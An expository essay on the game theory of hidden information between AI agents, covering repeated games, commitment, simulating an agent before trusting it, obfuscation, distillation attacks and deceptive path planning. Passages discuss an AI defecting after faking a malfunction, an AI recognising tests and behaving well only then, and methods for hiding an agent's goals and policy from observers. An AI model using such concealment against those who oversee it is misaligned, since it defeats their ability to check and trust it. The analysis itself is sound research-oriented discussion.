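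For two equally likely states, Renault's version of the proof limits the average payoff over T rounds to

cav u(1/2) + M/√T

where M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs. In the stock example, M is 1, so the attacker can average at most 0.35 over 100 nights and 0.26 over 10,000.

In this argument, the defender works out her beliefs from the attacker's policy, but she can hold him to the same long-run average without knowing that policy. She keeps a running average of what he would have taken per night if the stock were in the warehouse, and another of what he would have taken if it were in the office. She tries to keep both at or below 1/4. If only the warehouse average is too high, she guards the warehouse the next night. If both are too high, she chooses at random, guarding each place with probability proportional to how far its average is above 1/4. Over time, both excesses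 shrink towards zero, whatever the attacker does.

So an informed player gains nothing in the long run by hiding her policy, including any odds she uses to randomize. She only needs to hide the state, just as the defender with one guard only needed to hide her next draw.

### What the result depends on

The result is about long games. Renault notes that the informed player's average advantage can only shrink as the number of rounds grows. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), her total payoff over N rounds is N times cav u(p) plus an amount that grows no faster than √N. In one of Renault's examples, cav u is zero everywhere, but the informed player still earns about 0.4 × √N in total when the two states are equally likely, or roughly 4 over 100 rounds and 40 over 10,000. A secret with no long-run value per round can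 still be worth protecting in a short series of deals.

When a game has a natural end, the informed side may do best to hide its information until shortly before the end. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea behind cav u to solve a model of American football with 22 players. The attacking team knows whether it will run with the ball or throw it, and the defenders don't. In equilibrium, the attackers move the same way for the first half second in both cases. In Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, the informed player can reveal everything she is going to reveal in the first round, but in a game where positions keep changing, she may need to shift the rival's belief at several points.

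The informed player also has to know what the rival believes at the start. Suppose state a has a probability of 0.8 in the guessing game, and the rival knows this, but the informed player thinks the odds are even. If she uses the lottery above, a rival who knows the lottery's odds can hold her to 0.1 a round on average. If she had known the prior, she could have played Top every time, whatever the state, and earned 0.8. Renault cites a game in which only the uninformed player knows the prior, and its long-run value may not exist.

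Other assumptions matter less. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the informed player can still guarantee cav u under many ways of scoring long-run payoffs besides the average. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the single rival with a series of short-lived ones, like an agent that meets a new customer every day. The result still holds if each newcomer sees the full record of past actions. If the record is imperfect, the informed player can sometimes earn more than against one long-lived rival.

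The secret may also change over time, as a seller's stock or her need for cash does. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports that when the secret changes at random and only one player sees it, the game's long-run value still exists and has a formula very similar to the one for a fixed secret. The rival's inferences then go out of date, so the informed player has less reason to hold back from using the secret.

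If both players have secrets, hiding the policy can matter again. In an example that Renault takes from Mertens and Zamir, a player whose policy the other side knows can guarantee only −1/4 a round in the long run. If he knows the other side's policy instead, he can get 0. This gap is possible because the game has no fixed end. With any fixed number of rounds, the minimax theorem rules it out.

Outside zero-sum games, the players may agree on how to use the information. In what Renault calls a joint plan, the informed player sends a message through her first few actions, and then both follow a pattern of play that depends on the message. If either deviates, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. The informed player must do equally well with every message she might send in a given state, because otherwise she would send only the most profitable one. An equilibrium of this kind always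 exists when only one player is informed and both see all actions. In some equilibria, the informed player discloses information gradually over many rounds, but *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* finds that when players are patient, equilibria with a finite number of revelations can approximate every equilibrium payoff.

### When information hurts the player who has it

In all the zero-sum games above, the informed player does at least as well as she would if nobody knew the state. In other games she can do worse, even if the information is free and correct.

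In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI adviser can help defenders without also helping attackers. In one of their games, the adviser speaks only to the defender and wants her to do well, but she would be better off without it. The state is either A or B, with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff is listed first.

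| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender's guess is wrong half the time, so guessing gives her an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. She therefore declines to guess, the attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3.

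Now suppose an AI knows the state and can tell the defender privately. A correct guess gives her 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the AI always tells her and she always guesses. The attacker doesn't learn the state, but he knows about the AI and can predict that she will guess correctly. His best response is now L, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 2 and leaves his at 1.

The defender can't fix this by promising to ignore the AI's advice. If the attacker believed her and played R, she could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by using the advice, so he has no reason to believe her. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the AI could restore the original outcome by committing in advance to say nothing useful. In another of their games, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5 when the AI can make verifiable public statements about whether she is strong or weak, because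 the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness.

In a familiar example from economics, two firms sell the same product, which they can produce for free, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16 in equilibrium. Now suppose one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, and the other firm knows this. The firm that moves first produces 6, because it knows its rival's best response is to produce only 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the better-informed one earns 9. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses this kind of market to show that a player may prefer to know less. An agent that can read its rivals' moves in advance could earn less for the same reason if its rivals know it has this ability.

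*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Zero-sum games are the only class in which information never hurts the receiver, and this holds only if the players start with the same beliefs.

One objection is that these examples change both what a player knows and what the others know about her. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues for comparing the two situations within a single larger game. He proves that a player can't then lose by learning more if everyone else's information stays the same.

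In the AI adviser game, suppose a share r of defenders have the AI, and the attacker can't tell which ones. His expected payoff is r from playing L and 1 − r from playing R, so he plays R if fewer than half have it and L if more than half do. When he plays R, a defender gets 4 with the AI and 3 without it. When he plays L, she gets 2 with it and 1 without it. Having the AI gains her 1 either way, but all defenders lose 2 when the share rises above one half, including those who never had it. An owner in this position should get the information and hide that she has it.

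### News that destroys insurance

Public information can also hurt people who aren't trying to outwit each other. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while his neighbour's harvests are the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The farmers agree to split their total harvest equally, so each is sure of 50 sacks.

If a perfect forecast comes out before the farmers sign an agreement to share, the one who is going to have a good year won't sign. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. If the benefit from a harvest grows with its square root, this gamble is worth the same to him as a guaranteed 25 sacks. He would therefore give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks he would get from sharing to stop the forecast from coming out.

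Information revealed before people trade can leave them worse off, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) argued that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. The news does no harm once they have signed their contracts. Two AI agents arranging insurance for their owners would face the same problem if each could read the other's private forecasts before signing.

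A trader who alone learns a piece of news can gain a great deal from it. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad, and they can trade claims to corn in either case. A trader who secretly learns that the harvest will be good sells his claims on the bad harvest, which he knows are worthless, and buys more claims on the good one. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 come entirely from the other traders. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, nobody would have bought the worthless claims, and each trader would still have had 200.

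A trader who privately knows the harvest will be good can gain even more by putting all his wealth into good-harvest claims and then announcing what he knows, which drives up their price. In Aumann and Maschler's model, by contrast, the rival uses whatever she learns against the informed player in later rounds, so the attacker would never want to announce where the stock is.

The case against public forecasts is weaker when people can still change what they produce. If the forecast came out before planting, both farmers could choose crops to suit the weather, and the larger harvest might be worth more than the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together and finds conditions under which people are better off without public information, even if it is free and precise.

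## When being readable helps the agent that is read

In the market with two firms, the firm that set its output first and let its rival see it earned 18 instead of 16, because the rival then had to adapt to its choice. An AI agent can gain in the same way if a rival reads its code before acting. Being readable can also help both sides if a client will deal with an agent only after checking that it won't cheat her.

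### Gaining from a visible commitment

Suppose a dealer sells an old and a new model of a machine, and her agent can stock spare parts for only one of them. A client orders a machine without knowing which parts are in stock. A machine without parts is worth nothing to him. With parts, the new model is worth 2 to him and the old one 1. The dealer earns 2 more if he orders the old model, but stocking its parts costs her 1 more than stocking parts for the new one. With the client's payoff listed first, these payoffs match the commitment game in the 2023 paper on simulation by Kovařík and colleagues.

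| | Agent stocks parts for the new model | Agent stocks parts for the old model |
|---|---|---|
| **Client orders the old model** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Client orders the new model** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The dealer earns 1 more if her agent stocks parts for the new model, whatever the client orders. The client can work this out, so he orders the new model. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the client 2 and the dealer 1.

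Now suppose the client can read the agent's code before he orders. If the code makes the agent stock parts for the old model, the client's best response is to order the old model, which gives the dealer 2 and him 1. He gets half of what he would have got without reading the code, even though reading it was free and what he learned was true.

The dealer gains because the code is a *commitment*, which binds her to a policy before the client acts. Once he has ordered the old model, she would like to switch to the cheaper parts and earn 3, but she can't. She could write the same code for an agent that nobody can read, but the client would have no reason to believe she had, and he would order the new model.

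The dealer can do even better with an agent that randomises. If it stocks parts for the new model with probability q, the client expects 1 − q from ordering the old model and 2q from ordering the new one, so he orders the old one as long as q is below 1/3. The dealer then earns 2 + q on average, which is almost 2.33 when q is just below 1/3. This works only if the client can read the agent well enough to learn q, but can't learn the outcome of the random draw before he orders.

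Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy in a two-player game does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the original game. In a game without coincidental ties between payoffs, this is because she can commit to the odds from her favourite Nash equilibrium. The other player may be indifferent between several responses to those odds and could pick one that is bad for her, but she can prevent this by changing the odds slightly, just as the dealer keeps q a little below 1/3. With ties, her payoff may fall anywhere within a range, but von Stengel concludes that even then "the power to commit never hurts".

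Committing to a single action can hurt. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in games without ties, if the best commitment is a single action, that action and the best response to it already form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the player could gain by shifting her odds slightly towards a better action without changing the response. So an agent that can get more from being read than from any equilibrium has to randomise to get the full benefit.

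### When the rival's view is imperfect

Commitment may be much less valuable if the rival doesn't see it clearly. Suppose the client can't read the code but gets a report on which parts are in stock, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that the dealer stocks parts for the old model, he will dismiss any contrary report as an error and order the old model anyway. But then the dealer can stock the cheaper parts and earn 3, so the client can't be certain. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded from this kind of reasoning that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

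Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion holds only if neither side randomises. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, and when the noise is small, this equilibrium gives nearly the same outcome as perfect observation.

The dealer's game has one too. Her agent stocks parts for the new model about once in 200 times, so when the client receives a report of those parts, it is wrong two times in three. At those odds he is indifferent between the machines, and he orders the new one 51% of the time, just often enough to make the dealer indifferent as well. She earns 1.99 on average, almost the 2 she would earn if he saw the parts clearly. But in another equilibrium he ignores the reports and always orders the new model, and she earns only 1.

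Some evidence supports the reply. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, barring ties, a little noise leaves at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation nearly unchanged. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in how accurately the second player saw the first player's move. Experienced human players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

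A similar problem arises when looking has a small cost, because a client who is certain what he will see has no reason to pay to look. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy find that in many standard games, including markets where firms choose their output, even a small cost leaves the first mover no better off than if nobody could see the move. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), Pelosse finds that contests in which the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal of the first move have an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

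An owner who wants her agent to benefit from commitment should make it easy for rivals to read the agent accurately. She should also be careful about committing to only part of a policy. According to *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, a leader who can only rule out certain sets of actions may get less than if she and the follower had moved at the same time. She avoids this if her possible commitments divide her actions into separate ranges, such as "fewer than 100 units" and "100 units or more".

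### Why an agent may refuse to look

The client in the dealer's game would be better off if he couldn't read her agent. If reading is free, the equilibrium in which he gets 2 still exists, but so does one in which he gets only 1. If somebody paid him even a little to read the agent, he would always read it, and the only equilibrium left would be the one in which he gets 1.

A fee for reading doesn't protect him either. If the fee is 0.1, then in one equilibrium he reads the agent half the time and otherwise orders the old model, while the agent stocks parts for the new model 5% of the time. He earns 0.95, and the dealer earns 2.

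Refusing to look at the code helps him only if the dealer knows he will refuse when she writes it. Once the code is written, reading it can't hurt him, because the agent's policy no longer depends on what he does. He therefore needs to show her that he can't react to the code, for example by placing his order first or by sending an ordering agent that can't receive files.

But refusing to be read isn't always wise. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow bridge. Each would rather cross first than wait, but they crash if both go. In one equilibrium the first robot waits, in another the second does, and in a third both choose at random and sometimes crash, which is worse for both. Kovařík and colleagues note that in games like this, paying one player to read the other removes the random equilibrium and the one the reader likes best. The robot being read then always crosses first, and the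 reader always waits, which is still better for the reader than the random equilibrium.

### Reading an agent before trusting it

Both sides can gain when one can read the other, if a lack of trust is all that prevents a deal. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000.

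If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble earns more by having it defect, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will cooperate or defect. This is pure-strategy simulation, since she learns the AI's action itself. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

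| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts the AI blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice has to randomise between simulating Bobble and trusting it blindly, and Bobble has to randomise between cooperating and defecting. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the simulation to save the fee, and then Bobble would defect. Each side's odds must leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

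Let d be the probability that Bobble, the AI, defects. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it. These payoffs are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not she does. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts the AI blindly and nothing if she simulates, or 150(1 − s) on average. The two are equal when 1 − s = 1/6, so Alice simulates five times in six. (The fee doesn't appear in this equation, so a cheaper simulation wouldn't make her simulate more often.)

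Alice's expected gain over no deal is $16,250 (25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars), and Bobble's is $25,000. In about 1.2% of cases, however, Alice blindly trusts a defecting AI and loses all her savings.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the player who can be read could commit to a single action. The result also requires that, when the reader has several equally good responses to an action, the other player is indifferent among them. If simulating reduces the reader's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which the reader sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation.

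The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating isn't worth $7,000 to her, so she walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change. The model also assumes that the program she tests will be the one handling her money, and that the AI can't recognise a test and behave well only during it. Kovařík and colleagues expect the second assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents become more capable.

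### How private randomness destroys trust

Alice's simulation told her what the AI would do. If the AI chose at random after the simulation, she could learn only the probability of each choice. A 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much difference this makes, using an example in which Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan that it will use to make a $40,000 profit. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000.

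If Alice can learn the robot's draw, the calculation is the same as for Bobble. The robot defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates it 80% of the time. She gains 17.6 and Bob gains 20.

Now suppose she can learn only the odds. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob 20. If he replaces it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice still expects 18.8 from trusting it, so she trusts it, and Bob earns 20.8. Each further percentage point of defection raises his payoff by 0.8 and lowers hers by 1.2. He can continue until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her:

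20p − 100(1 − p) = 0

This gives a cooperation rate of p = 100/120, or 83.3%. If she trusted such a robot, Bob would earn 33.3.

But Alice must pay 2 to read the robot before she decides whether to trust it. She would recover that fee if the robot cooperated 85% of the time. Once she has paid, though, she can't get the fee back by refusing to trust the robot, so she will accept 83.3%, and Bob has no reason to offer more. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay to read it. If she isn't going to read the robot, Bob's best choice against somebody who trusts it is one that always defects, so she walks out and both get nothing.

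Bob can't solve the problem by promising a cooperation rate of 90%, because Alice would have to pay the fee to check it. He would do better to give up the robot's private randomness, for example by giving Alice the seed along with the code, so that she can compute what the robot will do. Bob loses 20 because his robot's draws are secret, whereas the defender with one guard had to keep her draws secret from the attacker.

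### How partial trust restores it

Alice can still profit from knowing only the odds if she has a safer way to deal with the robot. Suppose she can put her business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. There, she and Bob get only 10 each if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal only 25. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
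|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts the robot fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts it only partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice refuses the deal** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bob lowers the cooperation rate too far, Alice now switches to partial trust before she walks out. She prefers full trust as long as

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

or 10p ≥ 75(1 − p), which means that p must be at least 75/85, about 88.2%. At that rate, Bob earns 29.4 with full trust and only 11.8 with partial trust, so he doesn't go lower. Alice expects 5.9 from trusting the robot, which is more than the fee of 2.

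As in the Bobble example, Alice can't read the robot every time, because Bob would then have no reason to send a bad one and she would be wasting the fee. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot and otherwise sends one that always defects. If Alice reads the robot, she then either chooses full trust or walks out. If she doesn't read it, she chooses partial trust. When a share x of the robots always defect, not reading costs her 25x on average and reading costs her 2. These must be equal for her to be willing to do either, so x is 8%. She reads the robot 31% of the time, which leaves Bob indifferent between the two robots.

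| | Alice gains | Bob gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice can't read the robot** | 0 | 0 |
| **She can learn its draw (no partial trust)** | 17.6 | 20 |
| **She can learn only its odds (no partial trust)** | 0 | 0 |
| **She can learn only its odds (with partial trust)** | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Not every form of partial trust works. If Alice lent half as much on the same terms, she would gain 10 or lose 50. She would then prefer full trust down to 83.3%, and Bob would again leave her nothing. The theorem that Kovařík and colleagues prove for such games therefore requires an option with a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. In the original example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Full trust must also be valuable enough to Bob that he won't accept partial trust instead.

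The robot must also be unable to see how much Alice trusts it. Otherwise Bob could program it to defect whenever she chose partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she chose full trust. Her safer option would then be worthless, leaving her no better off than at the start. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't make both sides better off in any game where the agent sees the reader's action before choosing its own, provided the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both.

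They also found that reading the odds can help when two parties must agree on a project and trust each other. In their example, Alice and a robot, Bob, choose between two projects, and each gets 1 if they both stay out. Once they have started a project, Alice can abandon it and keep 9 or 10, depending on the project, while Bob loses 99. Bob must therefore cooperate often enough to leave Alice at least that much, which makes the reading worthwhile.

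So mixed-strategy simulation helps only if something forces the agent to leave the reader more than the reading costs. Even then, the reader may not use it, because every equilibrium of the original game survives. If Alice is certain which robot Bob will send, she has nothing to learn by paying the fee, so an equilibrium in which she walks out can't be broken this way. (Learning only the odds does have one advantage over learning the draw, which is that the agent can still choose a secret password.)

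### Choosing to see less

Bob's problem was that Alice couldn't count on getting anything in return for reading his robot. An agent can also face a reader who would use everything she learned against it. The agent then has a reason to behave so that she learns nothing, and the reader may do better by limiting what she can see.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a chief operations officer (COO) who must decide whether to close a branch. She wants to keep it open only if it is viable, and the probability that it is viable is 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and decides whether to buy new equipment. The table gives his payoffs.

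| | Invests, branch stays open | Invests, branch closes | Doesn't invest, branch stays open | Doesn't invest, branch closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Viable branch** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unviable branch** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The branch manager would like to invest only if his branch is viable, but he cares more about keeping it open. If the COO could see his decision and closed every branch whose manager didn't invest, he would invest even if his branch were unviable. She would therefore learn nothing from his decision, keep the branch open, and be right two times in three.

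Now suppose the COO sees only a report from a neutral middle manager. If the branch invests, the report is always "fine". If it doesn't, the report is "fine" half the time and "bad" the other half. The manager of an unviable branch gets 2 if he invests, because the branch stays open. If he doesn't invest, he gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so he is willing not to invest. After a "bad" report, the COO knows the branch is unviable and closes it. After a "fine" report, the branch is viable with probability 4/5, so she keeps it open. She is now right five times in six. The manager gets 3 if the branch is viable and an average of 2 if it isn't, the same as if he always invested.

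She could get the same result without a middle manager if branch managers believed her promise to close only half of the branches that don't invest. They wouldn't believe it, because she would want to close any branch she knew was unviable. The noisy report works because she doesn't know which branches she has promised to spare.

Whitmeyer proves that this substitution always works in simple communication games where the receiver, like the COO, has only two actions and cares about the sender's message only for the information it contains. She can do as well by choosing how noisily to observe the message as by committing to a response. The best commitment earns her at least as much as always taking her default action. She is therefore willing to follow a recommendation to depart from the default, because if she preferred to ignore it, she could earn more than the best commitment by always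 taking the default.

A company that screens outside AI agents could use a similar arrangement. If the company rejected every agent that admitted a weakness, owners would have their agents hide their weaknesses. It could instead let an auditor examine the agents and report only "accept" or "reject", with a fixed chance of acceptance for agents that admit a weakness. The auditor would have to keep the details from the company, which would otherwise be tempted to reject all the agents that admitted one.

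In simple games with two actions, well-chosen noise also keeps public information that arrives beforehand from hurting the receiver. Without such noise, she may want to refuse even free information, because it can lead the sender to reveal less.

Whitmeyer cites two experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim that partly support the idea. In one, people were significantly more truthful when an intermediary blurred their answers, but the information lost through blurring could outweigh the gain. In the other, mediation led senders to reveal more and raised the receiver's payoff.

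With three or more actions, noise may be a poorer substitute for commitment. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the receiver can fight an opponent, leave him alone or compromise. She does best by committing to sometimes compromise with an opponent who has revealed that he is weak. But if a noisy report recommended compromise, she would ignore it, because only a weak opponent could have led to that recommendation and fighting a weak opponent is better for her. Noise can also fall short of commitment if the receiver values the message itself. An employer who prefers educated workers might like to threaten to reject everyone else, but if she would profit from hiring any applicant, no report could make her carry out the threat.

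## How an agent can make its policy or weights hard to read, and what that costs

In the trust games, Alice paid a fixed fee to read the robot, but in practice the robot's owner has some influence over that fee. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues note that Bob might withhold every detail of his robot from an adversary and complicate its design on purpose. If he wanted Alice's trust, he could instead make the robot simpler or pay part of her fee. (He probably couldn't bring her cost down to zero, because she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.)

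Obfuscating an agent therefore means choosing how hard it will be for competitors to read. Some methods hide the weights, some hide the policy, and others hide only the goal behind the agent's current actions.

### What scrambled code can hide

Suppose a seller's agent must run on a marketplace's computers, where rivals can get the program. The seller could scramble the code so that it works as before but nobody can understand it. Ideally, a rival with the scrambled code would learn no more than he could by sending the agent inputs and reading its outputs. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program.

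Their argument uses two programs. The first contains two long random passwords. It outputs the second password when it receives the first, and 0 when it receives anything else. The second program takes another program as its input, runs it on the first password, and reports whether the answer is the second password. A rival who can only send inputs will practically never guess the first password, so he can't tell the first program from one that always outputs 0. But if he has its code, however scrambled, he can feed that code to the second program and find out. (The full proof merges the two programs into one.)

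These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding a particular agent well. Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

For example, the agent's code might calculate the $12,000 floor by adding 20% to the $10,000 the seller paid for the car. Another program of the same size could store the number 12,000. The scrambled code could have come from either program, so it hides what she paid. A rival can still find the floor by running the code and making it offers. If he knows the floor is a whole number of dollars between $10,000 and $15,000, he can find it in 13 offers by halving the range each time.

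A neural network is a program, so the guarantee could in principle apply to one. Cryptographers have known since 2020 how to build such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions. But the known constructions are far too slow to use in practice even on small programs, let alone on a network with billions of weights.

Owners can get much the same protection by keeping the weights private, as long as nobody steals them. But a rival may still be able to copy much of what an agent does using only its answers.

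### Copying a model through its answers

*Model extraction* means reproducing a model, or parts of it, from its answers. The best-known form is distillation, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as collecting a stronger model's outputs and training another model to predict them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) also covers attacks that extract a model's training data or its prompt. A negotiating agent's prompt usually contains its briefing.

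A provider can limit how many queries each customer can make, but a copier can open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped a typical account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses the same companies and three others of distillation.

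Providers have responded by hiding more. Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for copiers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company now restricts how these transcripts move between accounts, blocks requests that try to extract them, and charges for some of the blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that copiers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. If they spend as much as before, each piece of data costs them 10 to 100 times more.

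KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the reported drop in attacks itself, on its own platform, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. Protecting the reasoning may not be enough either. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and further training.

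These campaigns targeted general skills such as coding. A copy made this way doesn't contain any particular seller's briefing and may not share the original's mistakes, so a rival who practised on it would still have to check his findings against the real agent.

### Adding noise to an agent's answers

An agent can also make its answers less informative by randomising them. Suppose the seller's agent randomly picks a secret minimum between $12,000 and $13,000 for each negotiation and rejects any lower offer. If it rejects $12,100, the buyer learns little about the lowest price the seller would actually accept.

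But if the buyer can restart the negotiation, each offer of $12,100 has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted. After 22 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the agent has accepted at least once, which would show the buyer that the floor is no higher than $12,100. The agent can prevent this by drawing one minimum for each buyer and keeping it, unless the buyer has thousands of accounts.

The seller also loses some sales because of the noise. If a buyer can pay at most $12,400, the agent turns him down 60% of the time, even though a sale would have created a gain of $400.

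### Planning a route that conceals the destination

An agent's route can reveal its goal. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) consider a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer tries to work out which. The observer assumes the convoy's route is efficient. At each point, it calculates how much closer the convoy has come to each destination since the start, and considers the destination with the largest reduction in distance the most likely.

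The *last deceptive point* is the last place on the route where the real destination doesn't look more likely than all the others. Masters and Sardina derive a minimum for how far this point must be from the real destination. With one decoy, it is

(real to decoy + start to real − start to decoy) / 2

where each term is the shortest distance between the two places. Suppose both destinations are 10 km from the start and 6 km from each other. The minimum is then 3 km. On open ground, the convoy can drive straight towards the midpoint between the destinations, which keeps them equally likely, and turn off there. It drives 12.5 km instead of 10, whereas going to the decoy first would take 16 km. If the decoy were 14 km from the start, the convoy could conceal its destination until it was 1 km away, because the real destination would be nearly on the way to the decoy.

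Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems that used video-game maps. The last two columns show how often the destination was still hidden at two points before the agent reached the zone where any route would reveal it.

| Route | Average cost | Hidden halfway there | Hidden 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest route** | 215.9 | 40% | 22% |
| **Via the decoy** | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
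| **Straight to the planned last deceptive point** | 245.2 | 76% | 62% |
| **Avoiding every point that gives the goal away** | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the destination for as long as possible made the route only 15% longer on average, compared with 74% for going via the decoy. A human observer would also notice when the convoy reached the decoy and didn't stop.

All this assumes an observer who sees the agent once and doesn't expect a trick. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents that replan as they go, but its observer still expects them to take the best route. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a method in which a robot moves at each step as if heading for a randomly chosen goal, which may be the real one.

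Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested planners that hide their goal from an observer that learns. The observer guessed the goal after seeing 40% to 60% of a route, then found out the true goal and updated its model. Over 400 trips, it got steadily better at guessing the goals of planners that used existing methods. A planner that adapted after each trip also became easier to read, because the observer had already improved by then. Cao and colleagues built a planner that also anticipates how the observer will learn. Its goal stayed the hardest to guess throughout, though its routes were slightly longer.

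Even so, when simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, they caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the agent used. The capture rate rose most slowly for the new planner, but that planner was helped by seeing the observer's guess after every trip, which a real rival wouldn't reveal.

### Training an agent to reveal less about its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, found a way to hide a goal without any model of the observer. They train the agent to maximise

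E[r] + βI

where E[r] is its expected reward and I measures how much its actions reveal about its goal. If β is negative, the agent loses reward for giving its goal away. If β is positive, it gains reward for making its goal clear.

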